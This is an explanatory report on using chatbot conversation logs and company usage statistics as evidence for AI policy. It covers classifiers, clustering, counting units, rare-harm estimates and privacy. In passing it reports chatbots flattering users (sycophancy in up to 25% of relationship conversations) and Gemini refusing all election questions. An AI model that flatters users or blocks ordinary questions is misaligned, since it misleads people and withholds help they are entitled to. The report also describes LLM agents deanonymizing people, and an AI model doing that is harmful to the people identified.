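# Using chatbot conversation logs as evidence for public policy on AI

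## What conversation logs are and why policymakers want them

A conversation log is the stored record of a user's exchange with an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It contains the user's messages and uploads, the model's replies, and details such as the time, country and subscription plan. The companies that run chatbots keep these logs for their own purposes, including enforcing their rules and improving their models. Since late 2024, several of them have also published usage statistics, which are figures computed from many logs, such as the share of messages related to work. Economists, officials and legislators now use these statistics to argue about how AI is affecting work and society, largely because little other evidence is as recent or detailed.

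### What a log holds

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington digital rights nonprofit, separates the chat itself from its metadata. Some metadata describe the conversation: timestamps, model version, errors, refusals, breaches of the usage policy, and whether the user asked for a new answer or flagged a bad one. Other metadata describe the user, through account identifiers, device and location.

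Conversation logs lack context. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an outstanding payment. The user may be running a phishing scam or may be dreading an awkward talk with an associate about money, and the text would look the same either way. The log also stops when the user leaves, so the company cannot see whether the user sent the email or whether anyone paid.

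Logs come from three kinds of traffic. Consumer traffic comes from personal accounts, free or paid. Enterprise traffic comes from accounts under an employer's contract. API (application programming interface) traffic comes from software that calls the model directly, and there may be no person typing. Some enterprise customers have contracts under which the AI company retains nothing, as Nicholas notes, so there are no logs of their traffic to study.

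The choice of which conversations to study can determine the result, as estimates of how much chatbot use is for work show. *逾億人次AI互動數據揭秘 谷歌剖析全球用戶使用習慣* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, put more than 86% of conversational use of Google's products at home, outside any formal workplace. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, classified only about 35% of weekday conversations as personal in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, rising to just under 50% at weekends. Those conversations came from Claude's chat product and from Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. The two companies have different users and define "work" differently, and neither figure describes AI use in general.

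Usage statistics are also mostly shares, and a category's share can fall while its count rises. OpenAI's work figure for a given month is the number of sampled messages that a classifier (here, a language model that assigns categories) marks as work, divided by all sampled messages from that month, with small corrections for uneven sampling across days. Suppose users send 40 million work messages and 60 million others in one month, and a year later send 80 million and 180 million. The work share has fallen from 40% to 31%, but it would be wrong to report a decline in work use, because the number of work messages has doubled.

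### Surveys and exposure estimates

Before companies published anything from their logs, officials had two other kinds of evidence, and they still lean on both.

A good survey of workers or firms covers a known population, including people who never use a chatbot, and asks about every brand of AI at once. But federal surveys in the United States have other shortcomings. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, found that their questions about firms' use of AI often allow only yes or no answers, differ between surveys, and are not linked to data on what happened to the firms' workers. Response rates at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official jobs figures, have also dropped steeply, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). Senator Jim Banks, who has a bill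 to add questions about AI to federal surveys, complained at a July hearing that existing statistics too often miss how the tasks within an occupation are changing, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The Bureau plans a new survey on the public's adoption of AI and the time people spend using it, which FedScoop expects in January 2027.

Logs and surveys can give opposite results. Many surveys have found more AI use among executives than among junior staff. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports the reverse from ChatGPT records. Six months after a company adopted the product, early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than executives. These results could both be correct. An executive who sends two messages a day counts as a user in a survey but as a light user in a log, and OpenAI's records omit whatever that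 person does with another company's chatbot. Executives may also exaggerate their use when surveyed.

To estimate an occupation's exposure to AI, researchers take its tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks and activities that make up occupations, and judge whether AI could do each one. The occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks they judge AI could do. Edlich and Slok (2026) point out in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, that the first generation of this research relied on task descriptions and expert assessments. Researchers could therefore rank hundreds of occupations early on without data about use, but an occupation can score high even if nobody in it uses AI.

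Logs allow a third measure, observed exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. Anthropic computes it by matching conversations to O\*NET tasks. The June edition compared it with theoretical exposure and with about 9,700 Claude users' estimates of how much of their own work AI could do alone. The users' estimates rose with both other measures and were higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure. This is roughly what one would hope to see if all three track something real.

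This evidence offers weaker support than it appears to because the respondents are not typical workers. Around 30% have computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of employed Americans. Anthropic also concedes that it cannot conclusively identify the jobs of the people making the requests. For example, a question that matches a pharmacist's task may well come from a patient.

### The gap that Nicholas described

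In August 2024, Nicholas wrote that no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers or released meaningful figures on patterns of use. He called the result the "use case information gap", meaning that officials were writing rules for chatbots without knowing how people used them.

Trouble with chatbots is harder for outsiders to notice than trouble on social media, because people use chatbots in private, while behaviour on social media is often public. When children began eating laundry detergent capsules, a fad that Nicholas links to TikTok, researchers and journalists could raise the alarm and local health officials could respond. If a chatbot had suggested the same thing in private conversations, the evidence would have been on a company's servers. Companies did let outsiders probe their models for dangerous failures, a practice known as red-teaming. This can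 show that a model will produce bad medical advice, but not how many people ask for medical advice or what they get.

Nicholas argues for access on the grounds that officials have to make decisions about AI with or without usage data. The US standards agency NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and without usage data officials can only guess at the likelihood. Parents and teachers expected ChatGPT to set off a surge of cheating, for instance, but early research found high school students cheating no more than before. Trade-offs are also hard to judge without usage data. After tests found chatbots giving wrong information about US elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions anywhere. Nobody outside Google could say whether this prevented misinformation or mostly stopped people from learning how to vote, because outsiders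 didn't know how many people had been asking.

Scholars of transparency have argued for years that disclosure changes little when nobody with power acts on it, and that companies can use it to serve their own interests. Nicholas defends sharing chatbot data on the grounds that legislators were drafting AI laws, researchers in the field had money, and the data had a clear purpose. This answers the first criticism better than the second. He proposed three routes: users donating their own chats, companies publishing summary statistics, and researchers getting direct access to logs. Companies have mostly chosen to publish statistics, though Nicholas warned that the methods behind them can be opaque and that companies might use them for their own benefit.

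AI companies had reasons not to share chat logs. Chats contain medical worries, source code and sexual fantasies, and handing them over could be a grave breach of privacy. Chat logs are also commercially valuable to competitors. Nicholas cites a Berkeley team that spent about $300 training an open model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and reached roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance.

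### From research datasets to government agreements

Academics outside the AI companies moved first, assembling public datasets in 2023 and 2024. One of these was WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for donating their conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights), a system that analyses conversations in aggregate so that staff do not have to read them one by one. The Anthropic Economic Index followed in February 2025 and became the first recurring series of such analyses.

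OpenAI's economists and their academic co-authors published *How People Use ChatGPT* in September 2025 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In February 2026 the company turned that one-off study into a public dataset, OpenAI Signals, using the same classifier instructions. OpenAI (2026) wrote the launch report partly for policymakers. It suggested that uneven adoption across regions should shape where public investment goes, and that signs that AI assists workers rather than replacing them would shift attention toward productivity. These are sensible uses of good data, but OpenAI has a commercial stake in the conclusions.

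In August 2026 the acting US labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, told Axios that "the government does not have the data" and named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies that had agreed to share theirs. It is not clear from the Axios account whether that data includes conversation logs. Anthropic, which has published the longest-running series, is not among the 41 founding partners listed on the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page.

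That same month, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) described data on real-world use as "concentrated in a handful of labs". Two years after Nicholas wrote, many more figures are public, but the companies still hold the logs behind them.

### The main published series

Microsoft and Google now publish figures of the same general kind. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, but the sample left out enterprise and school accounts, as GeekWire noted. Google's ATLAS combines consumer products with API traffic, according to *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). OpenAI publishes separate data for personal plans, in *Signals individual data* (2026), and for employers, in *Enterprise signals*. The table's sample size for personal plans comes from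 the data dictionary that OpenAI issued with the first version.

| Series | Company | Traffic covered | Sample size | Unit counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index | Anthropic | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code, direct API | A slice of every day's conversations; seven-day samples in earlier editions | Conversation | Every few months; latest June 2026 |
| Signals, individual | OpenAI | Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts | 100,000 messages a month | Message | Quarterly; latest October 2026 |
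| Enterprise Signals | OpenAI | Enterprise ChatGPT and Codex | Over 10 million messages for the analysis of tasks | Message; output token per active user | Recurring; latest August 2026 |
| ATLAS | Google | Gemini app, AI Mode in Search, Gemini API | 15 million, according to Nordqvist | Conversation | Ongoing; first edition July 2026 |
| Copilot Usage Report | Microsoft | Copilot without enterprise or school accounts | 37.5 million, according to Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Conversation | 2025 edition, published December 2025 |

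The difference in sample sizes matters less than it seems. If OpenAI drew its 100,000 monthly messages independently and 30% were about work, the margin of error for that figure would be about 0.3 percentage points. For a US state that supplied 1,000 of those messages, it would be nearly 3 points. OpenAI's sample is therefore large enough for a precise worldwide estimate, but local estimates would be much less precise. Even 15 million conversations would not support a claim about people who use some other company's product.

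The unit that a study counts can change how much weight it gives to different uses of AI. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, its programming agent, has a single human prompt. The two have equal weight in a count of conversations, but the chat has about 13 times as much weight in a count of users' messages. Enterprise Signals counts output tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates. By that measure, OpenAI's agent, Codex, produced 64% of enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output in June 2026. The dataset on personal plans includes none of that activity.

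### From a conversation to a policy claim

OpenAI's instructions to its classifier give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a message that is probably work-related. If a real user sent that message, it would go through five steps before it could support a claim about policy.

1. Sample. OpenAI draws messages from personal accounts whose owners gave an age of 18 or over, and leaves out people who opted out of having their chats used for training. If the complaint sits in an employer's account, it never enters the individual dataset. Are the people in the sample the people the claim is about?

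2. Label. The classifier reads the message in the light of the earlier ones and answers 1 for work or 0 for anything else. The sender might be a personnel manager, or an employee at the kitchen table complaining about one. Does the label mean what a reader will take it to mean?

3. Protect. OpenAI strips identifying details, withholds figures for small groups and adds random noise to the rest. Is the number for a small state or a rare activity still precise enough to use?

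4. Publish. The company decides which tables to release. For countries, Signals gives a ranking by messages per person, with no totals. Which comparison would have changed the picture, and is it missing?

5. Interpret. A legislator sees the work share rise and concludes that workers need retraining. The figure counts messages, and a few heavy users can send a great many of them. How many workers does it describe?

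## How conversations are turned into statistics

A model has to label conversations before anyone can count them, and OpenAI and Anthropic do this differently. OpenAI writes its categories in advance and has a model pick one for each message. Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, can also build categories from the conversations by summarising each one and grouping similar summaries. Fixed categories let readers compare figures from month to month. Grouping can reveal uses that nobody thought to list, but the group sizes are much less reliable.

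### OpenAI's fixed labels

OpenAI strips identifying details from its monthly sample, then gives the classifier each message with a prompt containing one question. OpenAI's researchers do not read the text. The prompts about work and about what the user wants also include an instruction not to follow any instructions in the transcript, because the classifier might otherwise write a poem instead of classifying the request for one.

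There are four questions, which OpenAI printed in full with the first version of the dataset.

| Question | Possible answers | An example from the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message part of someone's work? | 1 or 0 | Whether ice reduces pimples: 0 |
| What does the user want? | Asking, doing or expressing | How to create a quarterly budget: asking. Rewriting an email more formally: doing |
| What is the topic? | 24 labels, merged into seven for publication | How to cook salmon: cooking, published under "Seeking information" |
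| Which O\*NET work activity does it match? | 332 activities, or unclear | Causes of the French Revolution: "Research historical or social issues" |

The boundaries between topics affect the published shares. "Multimedia" includes slides for a tax law conference and a spreadsheet of mortgage payments, along with pictures and videos. "Writing" includes translation, and "Practical Guidance" includes changing a flat tyre but not cooking salmon. These choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only the seven published names would guess several of them wrong.

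*Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reported that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. Some of the fall in writing could come from people who used to ask for text for their slides and now ask for the slides themselves. The first version of the dataset has only the merged topics, so researchers cannot use it to check this.

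Anyone writing about jobs needs to take the most care with the O\*NET label. OpenAI's prompt requires direct evidence that the user is trying to carry out the activity, but the French Revolution example suggests that little evidence is enough, and a teenager with a history test would get the same label as a historian. In another example, a beginner asks whether to learn Python or JavaScript, and the model is supposed to label this as evaluating products or technologies. OpenAI publishes one table of activities for all US messages and another for work messages only. Only the work table is much use as evidence about employment, and it is affected by any mistakes the work classifier made.

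### Anthropic's clusters

A study with Anthropic Insights begins with facets, which are questions about every conversation. Some, such as the number of messages, can be answered without a model. A model answers the rest. The system tallies the answers to multiple-choice facets. Open-ended facets, such as what task the user wants done, produce a sentence or so for each conversation, and the system groups these answers into clusters.

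*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) follows several public chats through the process. In one, a player of the online game Roblox asked why a crew would want ranked three-against-three matches when the top crews were online. Claude first wrote a one-sentence summary of the request. Another model then turned the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

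An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, which can be several thousand. The algorithm places that many centres among the points, assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Every conversation ends up in exactly one group, even if it sits halfway between two. Tamkin and colleagues describe the types of conversation as a continuum, so the algorithm puts some similar conversations in different groups.

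Finally, Claude read a sample of summaries from each group and wrote a title and description for the group. It also arranged the groups into a hierarchy. The Roblox question was in a group titled "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", which is roughly accurate. One level up, the title was "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies". At the top level it was "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", so a reader of the top-level chart could not tell that this category included someone asking for help with a game.

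Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the whole process costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, nearly all of it spent on reading and summarising them.

### How accurate the labels are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio from end to end on conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories and used Claude to generate narrower topics and then whole chats, 19,476 in all, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the chats without access to the categories, and then matched each group to one of the 20. This put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

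Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set, which contained 19,488 chats about harmful subjects in 18 categories. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing such chats, which made the test data worse, and partly to overlapping categories.

I would expect both figures to be lower on real traffic.

Claude models both wrote and labelled the test chats. They wrote each chat from a single topic, whereas real users ramble, misspell things and change the subject.

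Anthropic's staff also checked Claude's summaries by hand against 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by the company's safety tools. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. For ordinary traffic, the relevant figure is the 93% from the random half, with a margin of error of about 5 points because that half had only 100 conversations. The main problem was long conversations on several topics, where Claude sometimes left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the most harmful one.

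The staff then reviewed 5,904 assignments to 183 clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. That figure doesn't count conversations that belonged in a cluster but were placed elsewhere. It probably doesn't count bad summaries either, since the paper's example of a correct assignment is a summary that fits its cluster. If 93% of summaries are right, 97% of assignments are right, and the errors are independent, about 90% of conversations are both summarized and assigned correctly. This is still accurate enough to show that coding is a major use of Claude.

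Claude scored the same 200 conversations for harm from 1 to 5, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, where 1 would mean the same order. Claude therefore ranks conversations by harm much as people do, but its scores don't establish how many conversations are harmful, because a model that scored nearly everything a point too high could get the same correlation.

OpenAI's Signals dataset comes with less evidence of how accurate its classifiers are. The 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and their co-authors compared the classifiers' labels with human labels on public chats, but the Signals documentation refers to that paper without repeating the agreement rates. The downloadable tables give the work share to three decimal places without an error rate.

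Test results from public chats may also not hold for private ones. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers, the research groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of donated chats, where they could compare the answers with the text. WildChat leans toward casual and creative use. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's own traffic. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. OpenAI's classifiers could have the same problem, though whether a message is about work is a simpler question than most in the pilot.

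### Anthropic's advice on reading clusters

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), published in August, gives guidance to the researchers in that pilot. Anthropic is unusually frank for a company describing its own tool, and the guidance is worth reading before citing a cluster.

The most serious problem is that if a facet requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will supply one, even when the conversation contains no evidence for it. Anthropic gives the example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. Claude might record someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running, on the grounds that readers prefer sitting still. Similarly, a facet about what Claude did wrong would produce a fault for every conversation, and the resulting clusters would look like a survey of failures even if most of the conversations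 were fine. Anthropic's remedy is to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to run a separate classifier first and cluster only the conversations it flags.

Descriptions of harm also tend to be too strong. The prompt for naming clusters expresses a slight preference for names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps a safety team find problems. Claude also has a habit of overstating harm. It can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence". Cluster names also tend to reflect the worst conversations in the cluster, so a typical conversation may be much milder. Anthropic advises strongly against using clusters to measure how common a harm is.

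Anthropic repeats the 3% figure for conversations that do not clearly fit their cluster's description, but adds that the published accuracy tests covered only facets about topics. The 2024 paper did not validate facets about Claude's behaviour or the user's mood, so its accuracy figures should not be cited for them. An Oxford group in the pilot reported early on that Claude's refusals go together with users pushing back. The 94% accuracy figure does not support this finding, though it may well be true. Anthropic also removed all the results for one of the group's facets because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

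Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations in May 2026 covered more than one topic, but each conversation is assigned to a single cluster. At that rate, a sample of 250,000, the size of the Stanford and Oxford studies, would include about 25,000 conversations with at least one uncounted topic. Topics that people usually raise in passing will be undercounted the most. If someone spends an hour on a spreadsheet and then mentions a sick parent, the conversation will probably be counted only under spreadsheets.

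Clustering the same data twice produces different clusters. One run might put 3% of conversations in a cluster about algebra homework, while the next splits the same conversations into a 2% cluster about explaining concepts and a 1% cluster about solving equations. If the runs were a year apart, a careless reader would report that algebra homework had fallen by a third. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to find out what is inside each category.

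Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is a decent example of how to start with a classifier. The researchers sampled a million conversations and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier picked out the 6% in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and a model sorted these 37,657 conversations into nine areas, such as health or relationships. Another classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships.

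The checking is again the weak point, because the researchers confirmed only a small subset of the labels by hand, using conversations that users had sent in as feedback. People who press a feedback button are often unusually pleased or annoyed, so the classifier may be more or less accurate on their conversations than on other people's.

### Messages, conversations and people

Even if every label is correct, analysts must still choose whether to count messages, conversations or users. Suppose a chatbot has ten users in a week. One sends 91 messages about code, in seven conversations of 13 messages each. The other nine send one message each about something else. Code then accounts for 91% of messages, 44% of conversations and 10% of users.

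| Unit | Coding | Everything else | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 91 | 9 | 91% |
| Conversations | 7 | 9 | 44% |
| Users | 1 | 9 | 10% |

All three shares are correct. The message share is the most useful for planning computing capacity. The user share is the relevant one for deciding how many people need training in AI-assisted programming, and the message share would be very misleading for that purpose.

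Without the filter in the personal guidance study, somebody who asked Claude about the same breakup forty times could have appeared in the sample repeatedly. An Anthropic report on Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions per person, so a share of sessions may not match the share of people.

Counting users can mislead in the other direction, because a single message is enough for someone to be counted. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. A teenager who asked one question about photosynthesis and spent the rest of the week talking to ChatGPT as a friend would be included. The figure is evidence that educational use is widespread among these teenagers, but it gives very little indication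 of how much of their use is educational.

Average usage times can also hide a small group of heavy users. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Suppose 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on it and everyone else spent ten minutes. The average would be 13.4 minutes, which sounds harmless, but a regulator would worry about the 2%.

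### Why rare harms are hard to count

A classifier's mistakes have a limited effect on the measured share of a common category. If 30% of messages are about work, and the classifier identifies 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the measured share will be 30.5%, because the missed messages and the false alarms nearly cancel out.

With rare events, false alarms can swamp the real cases. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's users show signs of some serious problem in a given week. A classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

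- 1,000 have the problem, and the classifier flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 do not, and the classifier flags 9,990 of them.
- The total is 10,890 flags, or about 1.09% of users, of which only about 8% are right.

A company that published the flagged share would overstate the problem elevenfold, with a classifier that most people would call accurate.

If the error rates are known, the correction is simple. Call the true rate p, the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the flagged share q. The flags consist of detected cases and false alarms, so q = dp + f(1 − p). Solving for the true rate gives:

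p = (q − f) / (d − f)

With the figures above, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives 0.1%, as it should.

The false-alarm rate, f, has to be almost exactly right. If the company uses 0.9% when the true rate is 1%, the formula gives an estimate of 0.21% instead of 0.1%, about double. If it uses 1.1%, the estimate is slightly below zero. An error in the detection rate matters much less here. Using 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate from 0.1% to 0.11%.

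Estimating a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.05 points would take about 150,000 conversations that people had read and confirmed as harmless. It takes less work to read a sample of the flagged conversations and see what fraction are actually harmful. A sample of a thousand would estimate that fraction, the 8% figure, to within about 2 points. But this requires people to read the conversations that users would least want them to read, and it doesn't find the cases that the classifier missed.

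Real classifiers flag harmless conversations and miss harmful ones in ways that are hard to predict. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged people who wanted help with their résumés, probably because the documents were full of personal information, and players listing combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. The same classifiers flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. Error rates therefore depend on what people are talking about. If a new game became popular, the false-alarm rate could rise even if neither the classifier nor the amount of harm changed.

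Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio, which groups conversations into clusters, is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

### OpenAI's figures on mental distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) contains the best-known estimates of rare harms based on any company's conversation logs.

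| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied the percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million who talk to the chatbot about suicidal ideation. The multiplication is right, but "suicidal ideation" is slightly too broad, because OpenAI's user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. Only the message figure includes ideation, and OpenAI gave no user count for it. The three rows also can't be added together,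 since some users show signs of more than one problem.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change the reported figures significantly. It compared its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it did not publish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, or explain whether the percentages already correct for classifier errors. If the percentages are raw shares of flagged users, the formula gives the following results for 800 million users, using error rates chosen only for illustration.

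| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Users with signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users with signs of psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 1.3 million | 620,000 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 890,000 | 180,000 |
| 90% | 0.10% | 440,000 | Impossible (below zero) |
| 50% | 0% | 2.4 million | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 0.05% | 1.6 million | 320,000 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.05%, or one mistaken flag per 2,000 unaffected users, would be excellent for most classifiers. Yet if the detection rate were 90%, correcting for those false alarms would cut the estimate for psychosis and mania by more than two thirds. A classifier that misses half of all cases, however, could make the published figures far too low. Outsiders have no way to tell whether the true numbers are higher or lower than the published ones.

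Counting users instead of messages makes false alarms an even bigger problem. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, people who write a lot are more likely to be counted by mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per message, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 0.5% chance of at least one mistaken flag, which is more than three times the published rate for suicidal planning. OpenAI must be using a better method than this, perhaps with a second check on flagged conversations, but it does not describe the method in its post.

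The share of users affected over a year also depends on whether the same people are counted each week. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are always the same people, to nearly 8%, if they are different people every week. The published figures are consistent with both ends of that range, which would call for rather different policies on crisis support.

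OpenAI's post contains other percentages that are easy to confuse with these. Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, but this does not measure how many users are in distress. The new model's replies complied with OpenAI's policy in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million users would not show how many people receive bad replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

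OpenAI also estimated that the update had cut undesirable replies in real traffic by 65% to 80%. If many of the conversations used for that estimate were flagged by mistake, some of the improvement would be in how ChatGPT talks to people who were not in distress.

Despite these problems, the October figures were worth publishing. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the number in a suicidal crisis each week is almost certainly large, and the estimates are a reason to take its replies in these conversations seriously. But they are a poor basis for comparing ChatGPT with another chatbot, or one year with the next. OpenAI said that future measurements may not be directly comparable, so a later figure of 0.10% would not by itself show that anything had improved.

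OpenAI has said little since then about how common distress is. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million and described new ways of testing long conversations, but gave no new rates of distress. Applying the old rate of 0.15% to 900 million users gives 1.35 million people. The increase comes entirely from the growth in users because the calculation assumes a constant rate, and nobody outside the company knows whether the rate has changed.

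Some newer evidence on missed cases concerns a different system, the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

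The test produced two alerts from 450 prompts, but this doesn't give a detection rate because it is unclear how many of the prompts should have triggered an alert. An alert can also fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as a high threshold for contacting a parent or a fault in the link between accounts. The test still shows why claims of protection should be published with a detection rate. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists how often the system fails to send an alert among the things outsiders do not know.

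Even an accurate classifier would miss some harms, because they develop across many conversations. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that advised his family's lawyers, cites the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. According to court filings, he began using it for homework in late 2024 and gradually came to treat it as a confidant. OpenAI's topic classifier would presumably have correctly labelled many of his early messages as tutoring. Seeing such a change requires reading months of one person's conversations in order. Anthropic's studies each draw a new random sample from a fixed period, and Anthropic Insights does not yet support research that follows the same users over time.

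## Protecting privacy by summarising, grouping and restricting queries

A single conversation can contain enough detail to identify someone even without names, and following one person through months of conversations would make this much easier. Companies therefore publish figures and descriptions of groups, and use several safeguards to keep readers from identifying individuals. These safeguards seem to work well against outsiders who only read what the company publishes, but less well against someone who already knows a lot about the target or can plant conversations in the data.

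### Why deleting names is not enough

A few ordinary facts can identify a person when combined. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender could single out 87% of Americans (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026).

People also tell chatbots more than they tell search engines, partly because chatbots ask questions. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of knee pain. A search for knee pain reveals little, but a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the user may then explain when, where and during which activity.

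Ko and colleagues masked the names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations and gave the conversations to an AI agent with web access. The agent combined an affiliation, a research topic, a job role and the timing of career events, and correctly named one person. That person belonged to the researchers' own group, which had at most 12 possible users, so the test shows that such identification is possible but not how often it would happen. The same team also tried 40 search histories from AOL's 2006 release, chosen because the same places, jobs or interests recurred in them, and linked ten of them to named people.

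In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted about people's use of AI at work, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and linked six to specific publications. Some of these were theses, which have only one author, so the link pointed to one person. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Lermen and colleagues used an agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists, at $1 to $4 each. The agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct.

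Both teams had to check their matches by hand, since nobody has published the true identities. The interviews are also unusually revealing, because the interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output. Most chats about recipes or spreadsheets would be much harder to trace to a person.

The low cost is the more worrying result. Lermen and colleagues argue that the agents use the same clues as a skilled investigator but make the search cheap. In the past, removing names protected people mainly because hardly anyone would spend hours on a stranger's transcript. A transcript can also become identifiable after its release, for instance when a paper that a scientist described in it is published.

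### Summaries without personal details

Anthropic Insights never shows researchers the conversations. As a first safeguard, the prompt for summarising them tells Claude to leave out names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and other proper nouns.

Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 conversations by having a model rate how private the text was at each stage. A score of 1 means the text could identify one person or a small group, and 5 means it identifies nobody. They treat a score of 3, which means the text narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, as acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Every cluster description scored 4 or 5.

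The improvement is large, but the 1.5% figure is imprecise. The rating model got 2% of its 1,237 test examples wrong, so its mistakes could be as numerous as the cases it counted. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers made the private examples by inserting fictional details into clean cluster descriptions.

Summaries often keep personal facts other than names. For *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz built a local copy of Anthropic's system from its published description and ran 100 invented medical conversations through it. With Claude models, the summaries kept the patient's gender in 53% of cases, the disease in 49%, symptoms in 27% and age in 22%. Better prompts could probably remove more of these details, but only up to a point, because a summary that omits the disease is not much use in a study of what people ask about their health.

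### Minimum group sizes

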